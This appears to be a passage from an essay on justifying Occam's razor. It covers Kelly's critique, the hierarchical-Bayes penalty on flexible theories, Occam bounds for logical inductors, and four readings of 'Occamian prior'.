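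Kelly also limits his defence of Occam's razor to choosing between models with different numbers of adjustable parameters. He doesn't think the razor is a good idea for inferring arbitrary computable functions. Solomonoff induction and the domination theorem deal with inferring such functions, so his argument doesn't support them.

### Flexible theories spread their probability thinly

Another justification comes from Bayesian reasoning with two levels, theories and the specific hypotheses within them. Kelly, who criticises this argument, illustrates it with a minimal case. A simple theory S can be true in only one way, while a complex theory C can be true in k different ways. To avoid favouring either theory, we give each a probability of 1/2, and we divide C's share equally among its versions, so each gets 1/(2k). If the evidence then excludes everything except S and one version of C, S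 is k times as probable as that version. With k = 100, the probability of S rises from 50% to about 99%.

In a more realistic example, one theory says that a coin is fair, and another says that its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally probable. After 52 heads in 100 tosses, the data favour the fair coin by about 7 to 1, because the flexible theory assigned much of its probability to results such as 10 or 90 heads. After 70 heads, the data favour the flexible theory by more than 400 to 1. This penalty for flexibility follows from the laws of probability, and evidence can overcome it.

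*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* favors this account over Solomonoff's prior, which bases a hypothesis's probability on the length of its description in some language. On this view, it would be better to consider what a theory claims exists and how uniform its laws are. Theories would differ in their basic ontology, and each would start with the same probability.

Kelly objects that there is more than one way to be fair. If we give S the same probability as each single version of C, 1/(k + 1), S never gains any advantage. Giving "blue" and "not blue" equal probability, for example, is unfair between blue, red and yellow. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* concedes that it is unclear what should count as a theory. The astronomies of Ptolemy and Copernicus could be two theories, or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. It says that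 any reasonable definition would probably still constrain our inferences a good deal, but does not show this.

The Occam bounds can partly replace the assumption of equal probabilities, although this derivation is not in the published proofs. Let S be a hypothesis that Γ does not refute, and let C_1, …, C_k be mutually exclusive versions of a complex theory. By coherence, the average limiting probability of the versions is at most 1/k. By the Occam bounds, that of S is at least C · 2^(−κ(S)), where C is now the constant in the bounds. The ratio of P_∞(S) to the average version's probability is therefore at least

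k · C · 2^(−κ(S)).

If S has a complexity of 20 bits, C is 0.01 and the complex theory has 2^40 versions, S is at least 10,000 times as probable as the average version. If S and such a version predict the evidence equally well, the evidence doesn't change this ratio. This result requires no assumption about fairness between theories. It is limited because an individual version can be far more probable than the average, C is unknown, and the lower bound on the ratio is less than 1 when there are few versions. A complex S also gets the same advantage if the family of rivals is large enough, which takes more rivals than for a simple S.

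### What each reading of "Occamian prior" requires

Whether the Occam property justifies an Occamian prior depends on which of four things the term means.

| Reading | Does unexploitability imply it? | Other possible grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness: no unrefuted hypothesis has probability 0 | yes, in the limit | conditioning on evidence cannot raise a probability of 0 |
| A floor proportional to 2^(−κ) | yes, in the limit | matching every effective weighting up to a constant factor |
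| A ranking: simpler hypotheses are always more probable | no | a direct choice of weights for a list of rivals |
| Truth-tracking: simpler hypotheses are more often true | no | an assumption about the world |

Open-mindedness has the best support, and it hardly depends on the argument about traders. Someone who wants to be able to learn that H is true has a reason not to give it probability 0, whether or not a bet on H would ever pay. Justifying the floor requires either accepting that possible gains count even if they are finite in every world and never paid, or wanting P_∞ to be at least some constant fraction of each effective weighting for its own sake. Ranking all sentences by simplicity is incoherent, because the negation of a complex sentence is also complex and their probabilities must sum to 1. Mutually exclusive hypotheses can be coherently ranked this way, but unexploitability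 does not require it.

Even the readings that follow from unexploitability apply to a prior only in a special sense, because P_∞ comes before any observation of the unknown bits but after infinitely many days of logical reasoning. A logical inductor may give any hypothesis a probability of 0 for its first trillion days. The property therefore doesn't constrain the prior probabilities someone chooses today.
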